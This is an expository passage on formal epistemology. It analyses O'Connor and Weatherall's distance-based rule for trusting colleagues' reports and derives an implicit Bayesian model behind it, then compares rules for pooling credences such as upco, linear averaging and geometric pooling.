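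O'Connor and Weatherall say that the formula is arbitrary. They ran simulations with other functions, including an exponential one that sets the new credence in E to e^(−md), and found similar results. That function does not depend on the listener's prior. With m = 2 and d = 0.4, she ends up 45% confident of E whether she started at 5% or at 95%, which the factor 1 − P(E) prevents.

### The footnote

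The rule has the form of a Bayesian update with one step missing, since nothing in it explains why the new credence in E should take this value. O'Connor and Weatherall take up the point in footnote 23. One could instead, they write, give Jill credences about Ian's dispositions to share E if it did obtain and if it did not, given her prior for E and the distance between them. She would then find her new credence in E by Bayes' rule, given that Ian reported it. They make three claims about this alternative:

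- Doing it in detail would take "an enormous number of modeling choices that would also be largely arbitrary".
- The result would be a formula with the important features of their own, which they identify as decreasing steadily with d and staying within the relevant range.
- One can always apply Bayes' rule backwards to their formula, and so find a relation between P(Ian shared E | E) and P(Ian shared E | not-E) that must hold if Jill has such credences and conditionalizes on his report.

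They conclude that a reader may treat their formulas as what this Bayesian calculation would give if Jill's opinion of Ian took a suitable form, and they describe the suitable forms as families of distributions.

The third claim is true, but it is true of almost any rule. For any prior and any new credence in E, both strictly between 0 and 1, some likelihood ratio leads from one to the other. Even a listener who set her credence in E by the day of the week would have an implicit model in this sense. To judge whether the distance rule is a sensible way to treat a colleague, we have to calculate the ratio and see what sort of colleague would produce it.

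### Working backward

O'Connor and Weatherall do not carry out the calculation, and the working that follows is not theirs. Under the rule, the new credence in not-E is x(1 − P(E)), so the new odds of E are [1 − x(1 − P(E))] / [x(1 − P(E))]. The old odds were P(E) / (1 − P(E)). Dividing the new odds by the old gives the likelihood ratio of the report:

P(R|E) / P(R|not-E) = [1 − x + x·P(E)] / [x·P(E)] = 1 + (1 − x) / (x·P(E)).

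| Discount x | Implied ratio if P(E) = 0.75 | If P(E) = 0.5 | If P(E) = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 (anti-updating) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0 |

The ratio depends heavily on how probable the listener thought E was. If the listener thought E probable, a colleague at a fixed distance, with x = 0.5, is 2.3 times as likely to report E when it is true as when it is false, compared with 21 times if the listener thought E improbable. So x does not measure how well the colleague distinguishes true results from false ones. To hold that ability fixed, one would keep the ratio constant and let the size of the change in P(E) vary.

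A ratio doesn't determine the two reporting probabilities, since a talkative colleague and a taciturn one can share it. This is why the footnote speaks of families of distributions. But the rule also applies when the colleague reports not-E, and that report has an implied ratio of its own. If she always announces one result or the other, and x is below 1, the two ratios together leave only one possibility:

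P(R|E) = 1 − x + x·P(E), and P(R|not-E) = x·P(E).

### An honest-or-invented model

These probabilities can describe a colleague who reports the truth with probability 1 − x and otherwise invents a report, saying E with probability P(E), the listener's own prior. Whether she invents a report is independent of the trial and the treatment.

She then reports a true E either because she is honest or because she invents it, with total probability (1 − x) + x·P(E). She reports a false E only by inventing it, with probability x·P(E). These are the probabilities just derived. Multiplying each by its prior and adding gives

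P(R) = (1 − x)·P(E) + x·P(E) = P(E),

so the listener expects to hear E exactly as often as she expects E to happen. By Bayes' rule,

P(E|R) = P(E) × [1 − x + x·P(E)] / P(E) = 1 − x(1 − P(E)),

which is the distance rule.

The credence in H follows. An honest colleague and an inventing one are equally likely to say E, so after the report the probability that she was honest is still 1 − x. If she was honest, E is true and the credence in H should be P(H|E). If she invented the report, it has no bearing on anything and the credence should stay at P(H). Therefore

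P(H|R) = (1 − x)·P(H|E) + x·P(H).

Jeffrey's formula gives the same result. Substituting 1 − x(1 − P(E)) for the new probability of E gives (1 − x)·P(H|E) + x·[P(H|E)·P(E) + P(H|not-E)·P(not-E)], and the expression in square brackets is P(H).

The proof works for every x from 0 to 1, so it covers all of the ignoring version. It also works when there are more than two possible results. For example, if the colleague reports how many of ten patients recovered, an invented report is a number drawn at random from the listener's own forecast. The colleague need not be dishonest, since one who lost some records and filled the gaps this way would have the same reporting probabilities.

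The short formula gives the right result in O'Connor and Weatherall's numerical example. Two scientists have credences of 0.6 and 0.3 that a new treatment succeeds 60% of the time rather than 40%. The more confident one treats ten patients and reports seven successes, and the sceptical one moves from 0.3 to 0.45. She would have moved to 0.68 if she had believed the report completely. With m = 2, the discount is 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6, and the formula gives 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.45.

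Zack Davis's LessWrong post *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* (2020) rebuilds Weatherall and O'Connor's simulation in Python. Each simulated scientist discounts a report by the probability that it is made up, which grows with her distance from the reporter. Her new credence is the discount times her old credence, plus (1 − discount) times the credence she would have if she accepted the data. Davis notes that the paper uses a slightly more complicated calculation that accounts for the prior probability of the evidence. He did not quite understand the motivation for it, so he used his own version, and he doubted that the change would affect the main lesson. The equivalence shows that it could not have, because his line of code is the formula for P(H|R) above. The prior probability of the evidence drops out when one goes from E to H, and for any single report his rule and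 the paper's ignoring version give the same number.

### Welcome and unwelcome reports

Under the distance rule, a believer's opinion affects how often she invents reports but not their content, which follows the listener's expectations. This is odd, because the believer is the one inventing them. A listener who worries that a believer's opinions have affected her reports should expect her to invent favourable results.

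Take the listener at 0.5 and the believer at 0.9 again, with x = 0.4. Here are the distance rule's answers beside those for two believers from earlier, who are also honest with probability 0.6:

| What the colleague invents | Credence in E after a favourable report | Credence in not-E after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener expects (the distance rule) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| What she herself expects | 0.77 | 0.84 |
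| Always a favourable result | 0.71 | 1 |

A listener who uses the distance rule trusts a believer's favourable and unfavourable reports equally. If the believer invents the results she hopes for, the listener gives too much weight to a favourable report and too little to an admission of failure, which should settle the matter.

This also counts against the footnote's second claim, that a full model would produce a formula that decreases with distance. Suppose that colleagues are honest with probability 0.6 whatever they believe, and otherwise invent results in the proportions they expect. A favourable report from a colleague whose credence is 0.5, the same as the listener's, raises the listener's credence in E to 0.80. The same report from a sceptic at 0.1 raises it to 0.84, although the sceptic is further away. And if a believer invents only good news, an unfavourable report from her is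 conclusive at any distance, however rarely she is honest. Assuming that honesty falls fast enough with distance would restore the decline, but that is an extra assumption, and it doesn't help with the believer's unfavourable reports.

The invented reports also differ from one listener to the next. If a colleague's credence is 0.5 and two listeners' credences are 0.1 and 0.9, both listeners discount her reports by 0.4 when m = 1. The sceptical listener's prior for a favourable trial is 0.34 and the other's is 0.66, so one has to suppose that 34% of her invented reports are favourable and the other that 66% are. The listeners may disagree about her, but here each takes the percentage from their own prior rather than from evidence about her.

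### Improbable reports

The listener moves a fraction 1 − x of the way to certainty, so her new credence in E is at least 1 − x, however improbable E was. Suppose the colleague with x = 0.4 reports a result the listener had given a 1% probability, such as every patient recovering overnight. Under the distance rule, the listener becomes 60% confident that it happened.

That is sometimes right, as with Laplace's witness who has no stake in number 79. There the distance rule with x = 0.1 gives almost exactly Laplace's answer of 9/10 because, as in his calculation, a witness who made up a number would seldom pick 79. But a colleague who wants to impress people might well invent a miracle. If 30% of the colleague's inventions are overnight recoveries, the listener should raise her credence in this one from 1% to only about 6%, and lower her trust in the colleague from 0.6 to 0.05.

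Trust cannot fall in this way under the distance rule, because the probability that the colleague was honest is 1 − x both before and after the report, whatever she said. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, the rule sets the randomizer's probability of making each claim equal to the claim's prior probability, which is the only value at which a report leaves trust unchanged. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a more general version of this condition. They model someone who is told how a signal is generated, believes this with probability τ, and otherwise thinks that some alternative process generated it. This person's trust in the stated process rises if the signal was more likely under that process than under the alternative, and falls if it was less likely.

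In Noor and Yang's example, you get a text message from your sister's number asking for money. If she often texts, you will probably take it as genuine. If she nearly always phones, you may start to suspect a scammer, even if a genuine request from her would be just as good a sign that she needed money. The reason is that the text would be improbable from her but not from a scammer.

A listener who follows the distance rule with a fixed x cannot reason like this. Her new credence in H depends on the evidence only through P(H|E), so it makes no difference whether the result was rare under both H and not-H. People do seem to be sensitive to such rarity. Noor and Yang cite experiments by Saeed in which subjects updated less, on average, when the signal was rarer under both hypotheses but had the same likelihood ratio. Someone would respond this way if she suspected that an uninformative process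 might have produced the signal, and thought this process at least as likely to produce rare signals as common ones.

O'Connor and Weatherall want to show that communities can split without anyone being guilty of confirmation bias, so the scientists in their simulation decide how much to trust evidence by its source, regardless of what it tends to support. They consider this the more justifiable practice. It is a reasonable choice for the simulation but too strict as a general standard, because a person can, without any bias, lower her trust in someone who reports a miracle by asking how likely an unreliable person would be to say it.

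### The colleague's credence as evidence

The rule uses the colleague's credence only to measure how far it is from the listener's, and this distance determines how much the listener discounts the report. The colleague's credence does not otherwise affect the listener's credence in H. This is not a problem in the running example, because the listener had already taken the colleague's opinion into account before the report arrived.

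The case is different if the listener has just discovered what the colleague believes. Suppose both started at 0.5, and the colleague has since seen three favourable trials unknown to the listener, which raised the colleague's credence to 0.93. The colleague runs a fourth trial and truthfully reports that it was also favourable. With m = 1, the listener discounts the report by 0.43 and moves to 0.61. If the listener knew why their credences differed, she would count all four trials and move to 0.97. Their credences differ because the colleague has more evidence, but under the rule the listener treats the difference as a sign that the colleague is unreliable.

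Whether a colleague's difference in belief suggests better information or worse judgement depends on its source. In the simulations, the difference comes partly from starting credences that the computer picks at random. These carry no information about the treatment, and all the scientists hear about the same trials, so a listener has little to learn from a colleague's opinion. Few real disagreements between scientists arise under these conditions.

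Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show how unusual it is for a Bayesian to base her trust in a source on her opinion of H. They study models in which each person has a credence in a hypothesis and a separate expectation about how reliable a source is. Two people who differ only in their credence in H can never move in opposite directions on the same evidence, because the likelihood ratio for H does not depend on the prior for H. People who expect different reliability can, even when they start out agreeing about H. The distance rule makes expected reliability depend on credence in H, so two people who differ about H must usually differ about the source as well. A Bayesian may hold such a pair of opinions, but she needs a reason beyond Bayesianism itself.

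### Anti-updating

The honest-or-invented model does not apply when x exceeds 1, because the probability that the colleague is honest, 1 − x, would be negative. The implied likelihood ratio is then below 1, which means the listener becomes less confident of E after hearing it reported. The listener must therefore think the colleague is more likely to report E when it is false than when it is true.

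With P(E) = 0.5 and x = 1.2, a colleague who always announces a result must say "favourable" after 40% of favourable trials and 60% of unfavourable ones. She could do this by reversing the result one time in five and tossing a coin the rest of the time. In general, x − 1 is the probability that she reverses it. Suspecting her of reversing results goes further than suspecting her of bias, because a believer who called every trial favourable would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and a listener should ignore her.

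The rule treats welcome and unwelcome reports alike, so the reversal must work in both directions. If the same believer reports an unfavourable trial, the listener's credence in E rises to 0.6 and her credence in H to 0.54. She becomes more confident that the treatment works after a believer reports that it failed. For a listener at 0.1 and a believer at 0.9, with m = 2, a favourable report from the believer makes the listener certain that the trial was unfavourable, while an unfavourable report raises her credence in a favourable trial from 0.34 to 0.54. Both responses would be correct only if the believer concealed every favourable result.

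O'Connor and Weatherall describe the anti-updating listener as expecting others to mislead her. They cite Cook and Lewandowsky's finding that some conservatives became more sceptical about climate change after learning of the scientific consensus. Weatherall and O'Connor link this to what psychologists call the backfire effect, in which evidence moves people away from the conclusion it supports. Backfire is also possible in Noor and Yang's model, but only if the alternative process favours the opposite conclusion. Someone who merely suspects that a signal is noise will update less than a trusting person would, but never in the opposite direction.

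Experiments in Giampaolo Bonomi's *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) give some support to both versions of the rule. In the main experiment, American adults read an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, the CPTPP. For some of them, the same source also took a stance on abortion that they did or did not share. Others saw no message.

| Message | Change in support for the agreement when the source also took an abortion stance the reader shared | The same when the reader rejected the stance | Support among readers who rejected the stance, compared with no message |
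|---|---|---|---|
| For the agreement | +2 points (not significant) | −13 points | −11 points |
| Against the agreement | −1 point (not significant) | +20 points | −28 points |

The first two columns of figures compare readers with those who saw only the trade argument. In both rows, disagreement about abortion made the argument less persuasive. After reading the argument for the trade agreement, readers who disagreed with the source about abortion were less favourable to the agreement than people who had read nothing. The argument against it still persuaded such readers, though less. So people discount sources they disagree with, and sometimes, but not reliably, move away from the position argued for.

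Under the distance rule, learning that a source shares your view should also raise your trust in it, but Bonomi found no such gain. He argues that a trust-based Bayesian account, in its most intuitive form, predicts gains from agreement as well as losses from disagreement. He prefers the explanation that people distance themselves from a speaker whose moral views they reject. Another possibility is that readers assumed the source was like them until they learned otherwise, so agreement told them nothing new. The experiment used arguments about policy, so it is only indirect evidence about how scientists respond to one another's data.

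Whether a report of E should raise, lower or leave unchanged a listener's credence in E depends on the reporter. Some people are so unreliable that their reports provide no evidence, and a known fabricator's report can be evidence against what he says. The listener needs evidence about a particular colleague, not just probability theory, to judge what kind of reporter she is, and the difference between their credences is at best a clue.

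### Is the rule justifiable?

O'Connor and Weatherall claim that following the rule is justifiable, that similar heuristics are widespread, and that science could not do without judgements of reliability. They do not claim that it is rational for an individual to follow the rule. If your Uncle Matt says he has documents proving that Hillary Clinton had 46 journalists killed, and you know he also believes that quartz in the ground will align your aura, you have good reason to take the documents less seriously. Scientists ignore known quacks and would be irresponsible not to. In his 2025 lecture slides, *Polarization and Factionalization*, Weatherall still calls this kind of trust reasonable and common in science.

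These cases are persuasive because the listener has excellent grounds, independent of the uncle, for thinking he is wrong about quartz, so his belief is evidence that his judgment is unreliable. When two competent researchers disagree about whether a new treatment works, neither has such grounds, and a listener who marks her colleague down for disagreeing is assuming that her own answer is right. Gentzkow and colleagues' result applies here, because when people judge sources by their own reasoning, a small bias in that reasoning can greatly distort their view of who is accurate. The heuristic therefore works best when the disagreement is about something already settled, and worst when it is about the question under investigation.

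Weatherall and O'Connor's later model partly covers the uncle's case, because it measures distance across several unrelated questions at once. But it gives settled and open questions equal weight. If a colleague has the same credence in the treatment as the listener but differs by 0.5 on another question, the distance between them is 0.5, and the listener discounts her trial accordingly. The paper also mentions the option of basing trust on whichever belief two people share most closely, so that adding topics could never increase the distance between them.

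Weatherall and O'Connor call the strategy defensible for individuals and blame the damage on its use across a community. Davis replies that ignoring people because of their beliefs is reasonable only if you assume that those who disagree with you produce systematically misleading evidence. That assumption is false in the model, where everyone reports real data, and the listeners go wrong because their trust doesn't match how trustworthy their colleagues are. Under the implicit model, a listener with x = 0.4 behaves as though four reports in ten were made up, when none are.

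O'Connor and Weatherall could accept most of this. They point out that their simulations leave out situations where mistrust is useful. Their example is a research committee that tobacco firms set up in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results and which its audience could hardly tell apart from other sources. One commenter on Davis's post similarly suggested that discounting by disagreement might do better than believing everything when people shade their evidence towards their beliefs. It might, but the shading would favour the reporter's own side, and the distance rule discounts a report by the same amount whichever side its evidence favours.

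They also suggest a different heuristic, which they admit is harder to apply. Scientists could learn to be uncertain about sources whose evidence persistently differs, statistically, from what most other sources report. A scientist who did this would judge colleagues by their data, and could keep trusting an enthusiast whose trials had results similar to everyone else's.

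## When the colleague reports only how confident she is

Colleagues often give an opinion without any data. Suppose the listener has watched one favourable trial, so her credence in H is 0.7. A colleague then says she is 60% confident that the treatment works, but doesn't explain why. If the listener averages the two numbers, her credence falls to 0.65. Under another simple rule, upco, it rises to 0.78, which is higher than either of their original credences. Both rules are shortcuts for a calculation that few people could carry out in full.

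### The full Bayesian answer

Let q be the credence that the colleague reports. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(she reports q | H) / P(she reports q | not-H).

The ratio depends on the colleague's habits as well as on q. If she answers "60%" to every question, the ratio is 1 and the listener should ignore her.

In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) accept this as the correct answer for anyone who has the necessary probabilities, but they think it is too demanding for real people. Suppose a listener is considering two propositions and has one colleague, whose credences are always multiples of 0.25. The propositions can be true or false in four combinations and the colleague could hold any of 35 sets of credences, so the listener needs probabilities for 140 cases. With two colleagues whose credences are multiples of 0.1, there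 are more than 300,000 cases. Someone who has only just met a professor from the University of Helsinki also can't have had a prior view about what that professor would think.

The counting problem is much smaller for a listener with one hypothesis and one familiar colleague. If the colleague rounds to the nearest tenth, the listener needs only eleven ratios, and upco provides all of them at once.

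### Upco

Suppose the colleague started with a credence of 0.5 in H and is calibrated, meaning that when she reports a credence of q, H is true in a fraction q of such cases. Someone with no other evidence should then move from odds of 1:1 to odds of q/(1 − q) on hearing her report. The report must therefore have a likelihood ratio of

P(she reports q | H) / P(she reports q | not-H) = q/(1 − q).

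If the listener's own evidence is independent of the colleague's, given H and given not-H, the ratio is the same for her. She multiplies her own odds, p/(1 − p), by q/(1 − q). As a probability, this is

P(H | she reports q) = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

Easwaran and colleagues named this rule upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". With p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the new odds are 7/3 × 3/2 = 7/2, which is a credence of 0.78.

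A colleague who has run one trial of the treatment fits the formula exactly. She reports 0.7 if the trial was favourable, and a favourable result has probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Hearing her report 0.7 is then as informative as seeing her trial.

As with reports of a trial, all that matters is the ratio of the report's probability if H is true to its probability if H is false. In one of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, the colleague rounds to the nearest tenth, and if H is true she reports 0.1 with probability 1/55, 0.2 with probability 2/55, and so on up to 1 with probability 10/55. If H is false, the probabilities run the other way. But a cautious colleague who almost always reports something near 0.5 fits upco equally well, provided her rare departures from 0.5 have the right ratios.

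Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, list upco's three assumptions: both credences are calibrated, both people started from a prior of 0.5, and their evidence is independent given the truth of the matter. They simulated a world that meets all three. When both sources in that world report 0.8, the correct probability is 0.94.

### Shared evidence

Independence is the easiest of these assumptions to violate. Suppose the listener and the colleague watched the same favourable trial, and each has a credence of 0.7 because of it. Upco raises the listener's credence to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84, as though there had been two trials. The listener should stay at 0.7, because the colleague's report contains nothing new.

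If the listener knows what evidence they share, she can divide it out. Suppose that after watching that trial together, each of them ran another one privately, and both private trials were favourable. Each now has odds of 49:9, a credence of 0.84. Upco multiplies these odds and gives 0.97, which is too high because the shared trial is counted twice. Dividing the product by the shared trial's ratio of 7/3 gives the correct odds of 343:27, or 0.93. Easwaran and colleagues apply the same correction to friends in Southern California who are planning a Saturday at the beach. They all know it is sunny there 80% of the time, so a friend who reports 80% gives the others no new information about Saturday.

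Colleagues can also come to share evidence by talking to each other. In another of their examples, a listener whose credence is 0.8 consults two people who are each at 0.6 on separate evidence, and upco takes her to 0.9. If those two talk first and use upco on each other's credences, each arrives at 0.69. If the listener then applies upco to both, she reaches 0.95, because she has counted each original opinion twice.

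People with the same data can still be independent in the relevant way if they might make separate mistakes. Two friends splitting a restaurant bill both see the total, but one friend's slip in arithmetic doesn't make the other's more likely. If both get $43, each should become more confident in that answer. Easwaran and colleagues also discuss two meteorologists who study the same data. Each thinks the data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, is 75% confident that the right figure is 60%, and so has a credence of 0.55 in rain. Their agreement should make them 90% confident in the 60% figure, which raises their credence in rain to 0.58. Applying upco directly to the two credences of 0.55 would give 0.60, because it would count two readings of one set of data as two sets of data.

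### Why agreement can raise confidence

Easwaran and colleagues argue that a sensible compromise should often fall outside the range between the two original opinions, contrary to what many people expect. They call this effect synergy. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug and asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently. The colleague is 96% confident of the same dose. Upco raises both doctors' confidence above 99.8%, whereas averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident even though the colleague has confirmed the answer.

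Their general argument doesn't depend on upco. Suppose you and a companion watch a horse race, and each of you is 80% confident that horse A won. If she is more likely to report 80% when A has won than when A has lost, then her report is evidence that A won. Evidence for a claim should raise your credence in it wherever that credence started, so yours should rise above 80%. To stay at 80%, you would have to think her report equally likely whether or not A won.

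Averaging therefore treats the agreement of an independent, competent colleague as no evidence at all. Upco instead matches what probability theory implies about juries whose members err independently and are equally likely to be right. The strength of their verdict depends on how many more votes the majority has than the minority. If each juror is 80% reliable, a vote of 10 to 0 is as strong as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000.

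Reinforcement has a limit when the opinion is about a chance event. Suppose ten people each have a credence of 0.7 in H on separate evidence, and so each give the next trial a probability of 0.58 of being favourable. Applying upco to those ten forecasts would produce 0.96, although no trial of this treatment can have a probability above 0.7 of being favourable. The listener should instead apply upco to their credences in H and calculate a forecast from the result. That forecast can approach 0.7 but not exceed it. Easwaran and colleagues recommend this order whenever a colleague's evidence bears on an outcome only through its chance.

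### Adding the colleague's evidence

Upco's justification is also clearest for hypotheses about chance. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two friends with a coin of unknown bias, who at first think every bias equally likely. Each privately tosses it 20 times. One gets 5 heads and the other 15. Averaging their opinions about the bias gives a curve with two humps, one near each friend's estimate. Upco gives the curve that either of them would have reached by seeing all 40 tosses, with a single peak at a bias of 1/2, a fair coin. The listener has in effect added her friend's evidence to her own without being told what it was. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, credit this result to Franz Dietrich, who showed it in 2010.

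The result holds only if the two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, their evidence is independent given the hypothesis, and the colleague's prior was uniform. The trials in the running example meet the first two conditions, because H and not-H each fix the chance of a favourable result.

The third can easily fail. Suppose the colleague began with a sceptical credence of 0.2 and then saw one favourable trial, which raised it to 0.37. A listener at 0.5 who applies upco will drop to 0.37, even though the only evidence either of them has seen is favourable. If the listener knows the colleague's prior, she can divide it out as she would a shared trial. The colleague's odds of 7:12 divided by her prior odds of 1:4 give 7:3, and the listener correctly moves to 0.7. Easwaran and colleagues use the same division for a basketball fan who is too hopeful about his team.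 If the listener treats 0.6 as the fan's starting point, a report of 0.6 leaves her credence unchanged, and a report of 0.5 lowers it.

A listener who doesn't know the prior cannot make this correction. *Pooling, Products, and Priors* shows that using upco instead gives the same answer as merging the two priors by upco and then conditioning on everyone's evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that this is reasonable if the listener thinks the colleague's prior reflects some insight of its own. A sceptic deserves this deference if her doubts come from seeing many similar drugs fail, but not if they come from a gloomy temperament.

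### What averaging assumes

To work backward from averaging, suppose the listener moves to (1 − w)p + wq, where w is the weight she gives the colleague. For a simple average, w is 1/2. A Bayesian can't expect a report to raise or lower her credence on average, so the expected value of this expression must be p. That requires

(1 − w)p + w × (the credence she expects the colleague to have) = p.

Unless w is 0, this holds only if she expects the colleague's credence to equal her own on average. If she does, a Bayesian model exists, because any distribution of reports with mean p gives consistent probabilities when P(H | the colleague reports q) is set to the weighted average.

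The condition fails in the simplest version of the running example. The listener is at 0.7 after one favourable trial. The colleague started at 0.5 and has run one trial of her own, with a result the listener doesn't know:

| Colleague's credence | Probability the listener gives it | Listener's credence if she averages | If she uses upco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
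| Expected value: 0.53 | | 0.62 | 0.70 |

A listener who plans to average her confidence with her colleague's already expects, before hearing the report, that her confidence in the treatment will fall from 0.7 to 0.62. A colleague without her evidence will probably be less confident than she is, and by averaging she would treat the colleague's lack of evidence as evidence against the treatment.

The condition holds if the colleague also saw the listener's trial and then ran a second one. Her credence will then be 0.84 or 0.5, and the listener expects it to be 0.7 on average. But if she is honest and competent, the listener should adopt her credence outright, since it rests on all the evidence either of them has. Averaging the two credences is right if the listener instead applies the honest-or-invented model behind the distance rule to the second trial, with the discount fixed at 0.5.

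Tammet and colleagues describe another situation that calls for averaging, in which exactly one of the two numbers applies. For example, a question about "Cambridge" might be equally likely to mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the answer is yes with probability 0.3 for one city and 0.8 for the other, the probability of yes is the average, 0.55.

A linear rule can also work when the credence the listener expects from her colleague, μ, differs from her own, p. If the colleague reports q, the listener moves to p + w(q − μ), so she responds only to the difference between the report and what she expected. In the table, μ is 0.53, and a weight of 0.86 gives the same answers as upco, including the rise to 0.84. Easwaran and colleagues note that the statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish explored linear rules with less restricted weights in 1985. Ordinary averaging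 can't produce reinforcement because its weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

### Two experts, and two people with one prior

Averaging has another problem when there are two experts. Suppose a listener would adopt either expert's credence if she heard it alone, and would take the average if she heard both. After she hears only the first expert, her expected value for the average must equal that expert's credence, so her expected value for the second expert's credence must equal it too. The same is true if she hears the second expert first. If each of two quantities is the expected value of the other, they are certain to be equal. So she can consistently plan to average only if she is sure that the experts will never disagree. Pettigrew and Weisberg attribute this result to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, and the philosopher Richard Bradley takes it as a reason to reject linear averaging.

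The argument also covers a listener and a colleague who started with the same prior and updated correctly on different evidence. Anyone who still held that prior would regard each of them as an expert. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, cite the known result that averaging cannot match the full Bayesian response here, except in trivial cases. They show that geometric pooling sometimes can. For a yes-or-no question, geometric pooling takes the square root of the product of the two odds. If both people are at 0.7, the pooled probability is also 0.7, which is right if they share all their evidence.

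No formula for combining two experts' opinions can be right in every case, because the correct combination depends on how their evidence is related. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2024) works through three examples in which different prior beliefs about that relationship lead to different answers.

Steele (2012), in *Testimony as Evidence*, is more sympathetic to averaging. She defends it against an earlier argument by Bradley that it is incompatible with Bayesian updating, and against difficulties that arise when someone hears several opinions in turn. But she finds that the defence requires a very delicate interpretation of the weights, which supporters of averaging usually explain as measures of respect for each person. She then proposes a minimal account of what the parameters in any shortcut rule should do, and concludes that standard averaging doesn't satisfy it.

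An example from Easwaran et al. shows why the weights are hard to interpret. A listener with confidence 0.3 meets one colleague at 0.5 and another at 0.8. If she takes a simple average each time, she ends at 0.6 when she meets the colleague at 0.5 first and at 0.525 when she meets the other first. If she instead gives the first colleague she meets a weight of 1/2 and the second a weight of 1/3, she ends at 0.533 in either order. But then the weight a colleague gets depends on when the listener meets her, as well as on how much the listener respects her.

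Averaging can also distort what people agree about. In Jehle and Fitelson (2009), *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, two people both think that claim A counts slightly against claim B. On learning that A was true, one would lower her credence in B from 0.40 to 0.33, and the other would lower his from 0.70 to 0.69. If they average their credences in every combination of A and B being true or false, they will both think that A supports B, and learning A would raise their credence in B from 0.55 to 0.59.

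### The order of consultation

A listener who changes her credence in one claim usually has to adjust her credences in others. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) consider someone who combines her credence in a claim with a columnist's, updates her other credences by Jeffrey conditionalization, and then does the same with a second columnist's opinion about another claim. They ask which ways of combining credences guarantee that she ends up with the same credences whichever column she reads first.

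In their example, a reader thinks that two candidates, here called X and Y, might win their seats. One columnist gives X an 80% chance, and another gives Y a 60% chance. With upco, each column multiplies the relative weights of the four possible outcomes:

| | Both win | Only X wins | Only Y wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's starting weights | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Multiply for the column on X | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
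| Multiply for the column on Y | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Final weights | 144 | 32 | 24 | 32 |

The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the reader always ends with a credence of 0.76 in X and 0.72 in Y. If she averages instead, her final credence in Y is 0.59 when she reads about X first and 0.63 when she reads about Y first.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule with this guarantee among those that meet four conditions:

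- **Monotonicity:** when the other person is at 0.5, a higher credence of your own leads to a higher combined credence.
- **Uniformity preservation:** two people at 0.5 stay at 0.5.
- **Continuity:** the combined credence doesn't jump when one of the original credences changes very slightly.
- **Symmetry:** it makes no difference which person holds which credence.

The proof uses a theorem by Carl Wagner, which implies that a given opinion must multiply the reader's odds for the claim by the same factor whether the reader sees it first or second. If that factor depends only on the columnist's credence, it must be proportional to the columnist's odds by symmetry, and equal to them by uniformity preservation. Without symmetry, other rules would qualify, such as never changing your credence.

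Averaging, geometric pooling and harmonic pooling all meet the four conditions, so the theorem separates upco from its usual rivals. It doesn't show that upco is right about any particular colleague. If two columnists relied on the same poll, a reader using upco would count it twice, whichever column came first. Pettigrew and Weisberg restrict their claim to cases where the two people are equally competent and well informed, only their credences matter, and the order is irrelevant. As an example where order matters, they describe a pundit who is so insulted at being consulted second that he adopts wild views. Full conditionalization on both opinions also gives the same result in either order, whatever the listener's likelihoods, so a listener who can correct for a shared poll can do so without losing order independence.

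### A colleague who exaggerates

Upco takes the colleague's stated confidence literally. Suppose instead that she overstates it in both directions, so that when her evidence justifies odds of 3:1 she reports 9:1. Tammet and colleagues consider sources who multiply the logarithm of their odds by some factor k, which is the same as raising the odds to the power k. In this case k is 2. The listener can undo the exaggeration by using the likelihood ratio

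P(she reports q | H) / P(she reports q | not-H) = [q/(1 − q)]^(1/k).

If this colleague reports 0.9, a listener whose own probability is 0.7 should multiply her odds by 3 rather than 9, which takes her to 0.88 instead of 0.95. If the colleague reports 0.1, the listener should fall to 0.44 instead of 0.21. A report of 0.5 still has no effect, whereas the same report from the hopeful basketball fan should lower the listener's probability.

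A colleague who is too cautious has a k below 1. Easwaran and colleagues point out that squaring someone's odds out of respect for her has an odd consequence. If she reports 0.8, a listener at 0.5 goes to 0.94, and so must believe that she has underrated her own evidence. Tammet and colleagues cite studies of forecasting tournaments in which averaging the forecasters' log-odds and then moving the resulting probability further from 0.5 improved the scores. This could be because the forecasters had partly separate evidence, or because each of them was too cautious.

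An exponent below 1 may likewise suit either a colleague whose reports are too extreme or a calibrated colleague whose evidence overlaps with other people's. The listener can tell them apart by comparing the colleague's past credences with what happened. If half of all the claims she judged were true, the claims she gave 0.9 will have been true 90% of the time if she is calibrated, and 75% of the time if she doubles her log-odds.

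## When a simple rule has a Bayesian model behind it

When the discount x is at most 1, the distance rule gives the same answers as conditioning on an honest-or-invented model. In a footnote, O'Connor and Weatherall take the existence of some such model as grounds for reading their rule as unstated Bayesian reasoning. How strong those grounds are depends on what the model has to explain. Some model fits almost any single change of belief. It is harder to find one that covers everything the colleague might have said, harder still if her disposition has to be believable, and hardest if that disposition has to stay the same over several reports.

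### One change of belief

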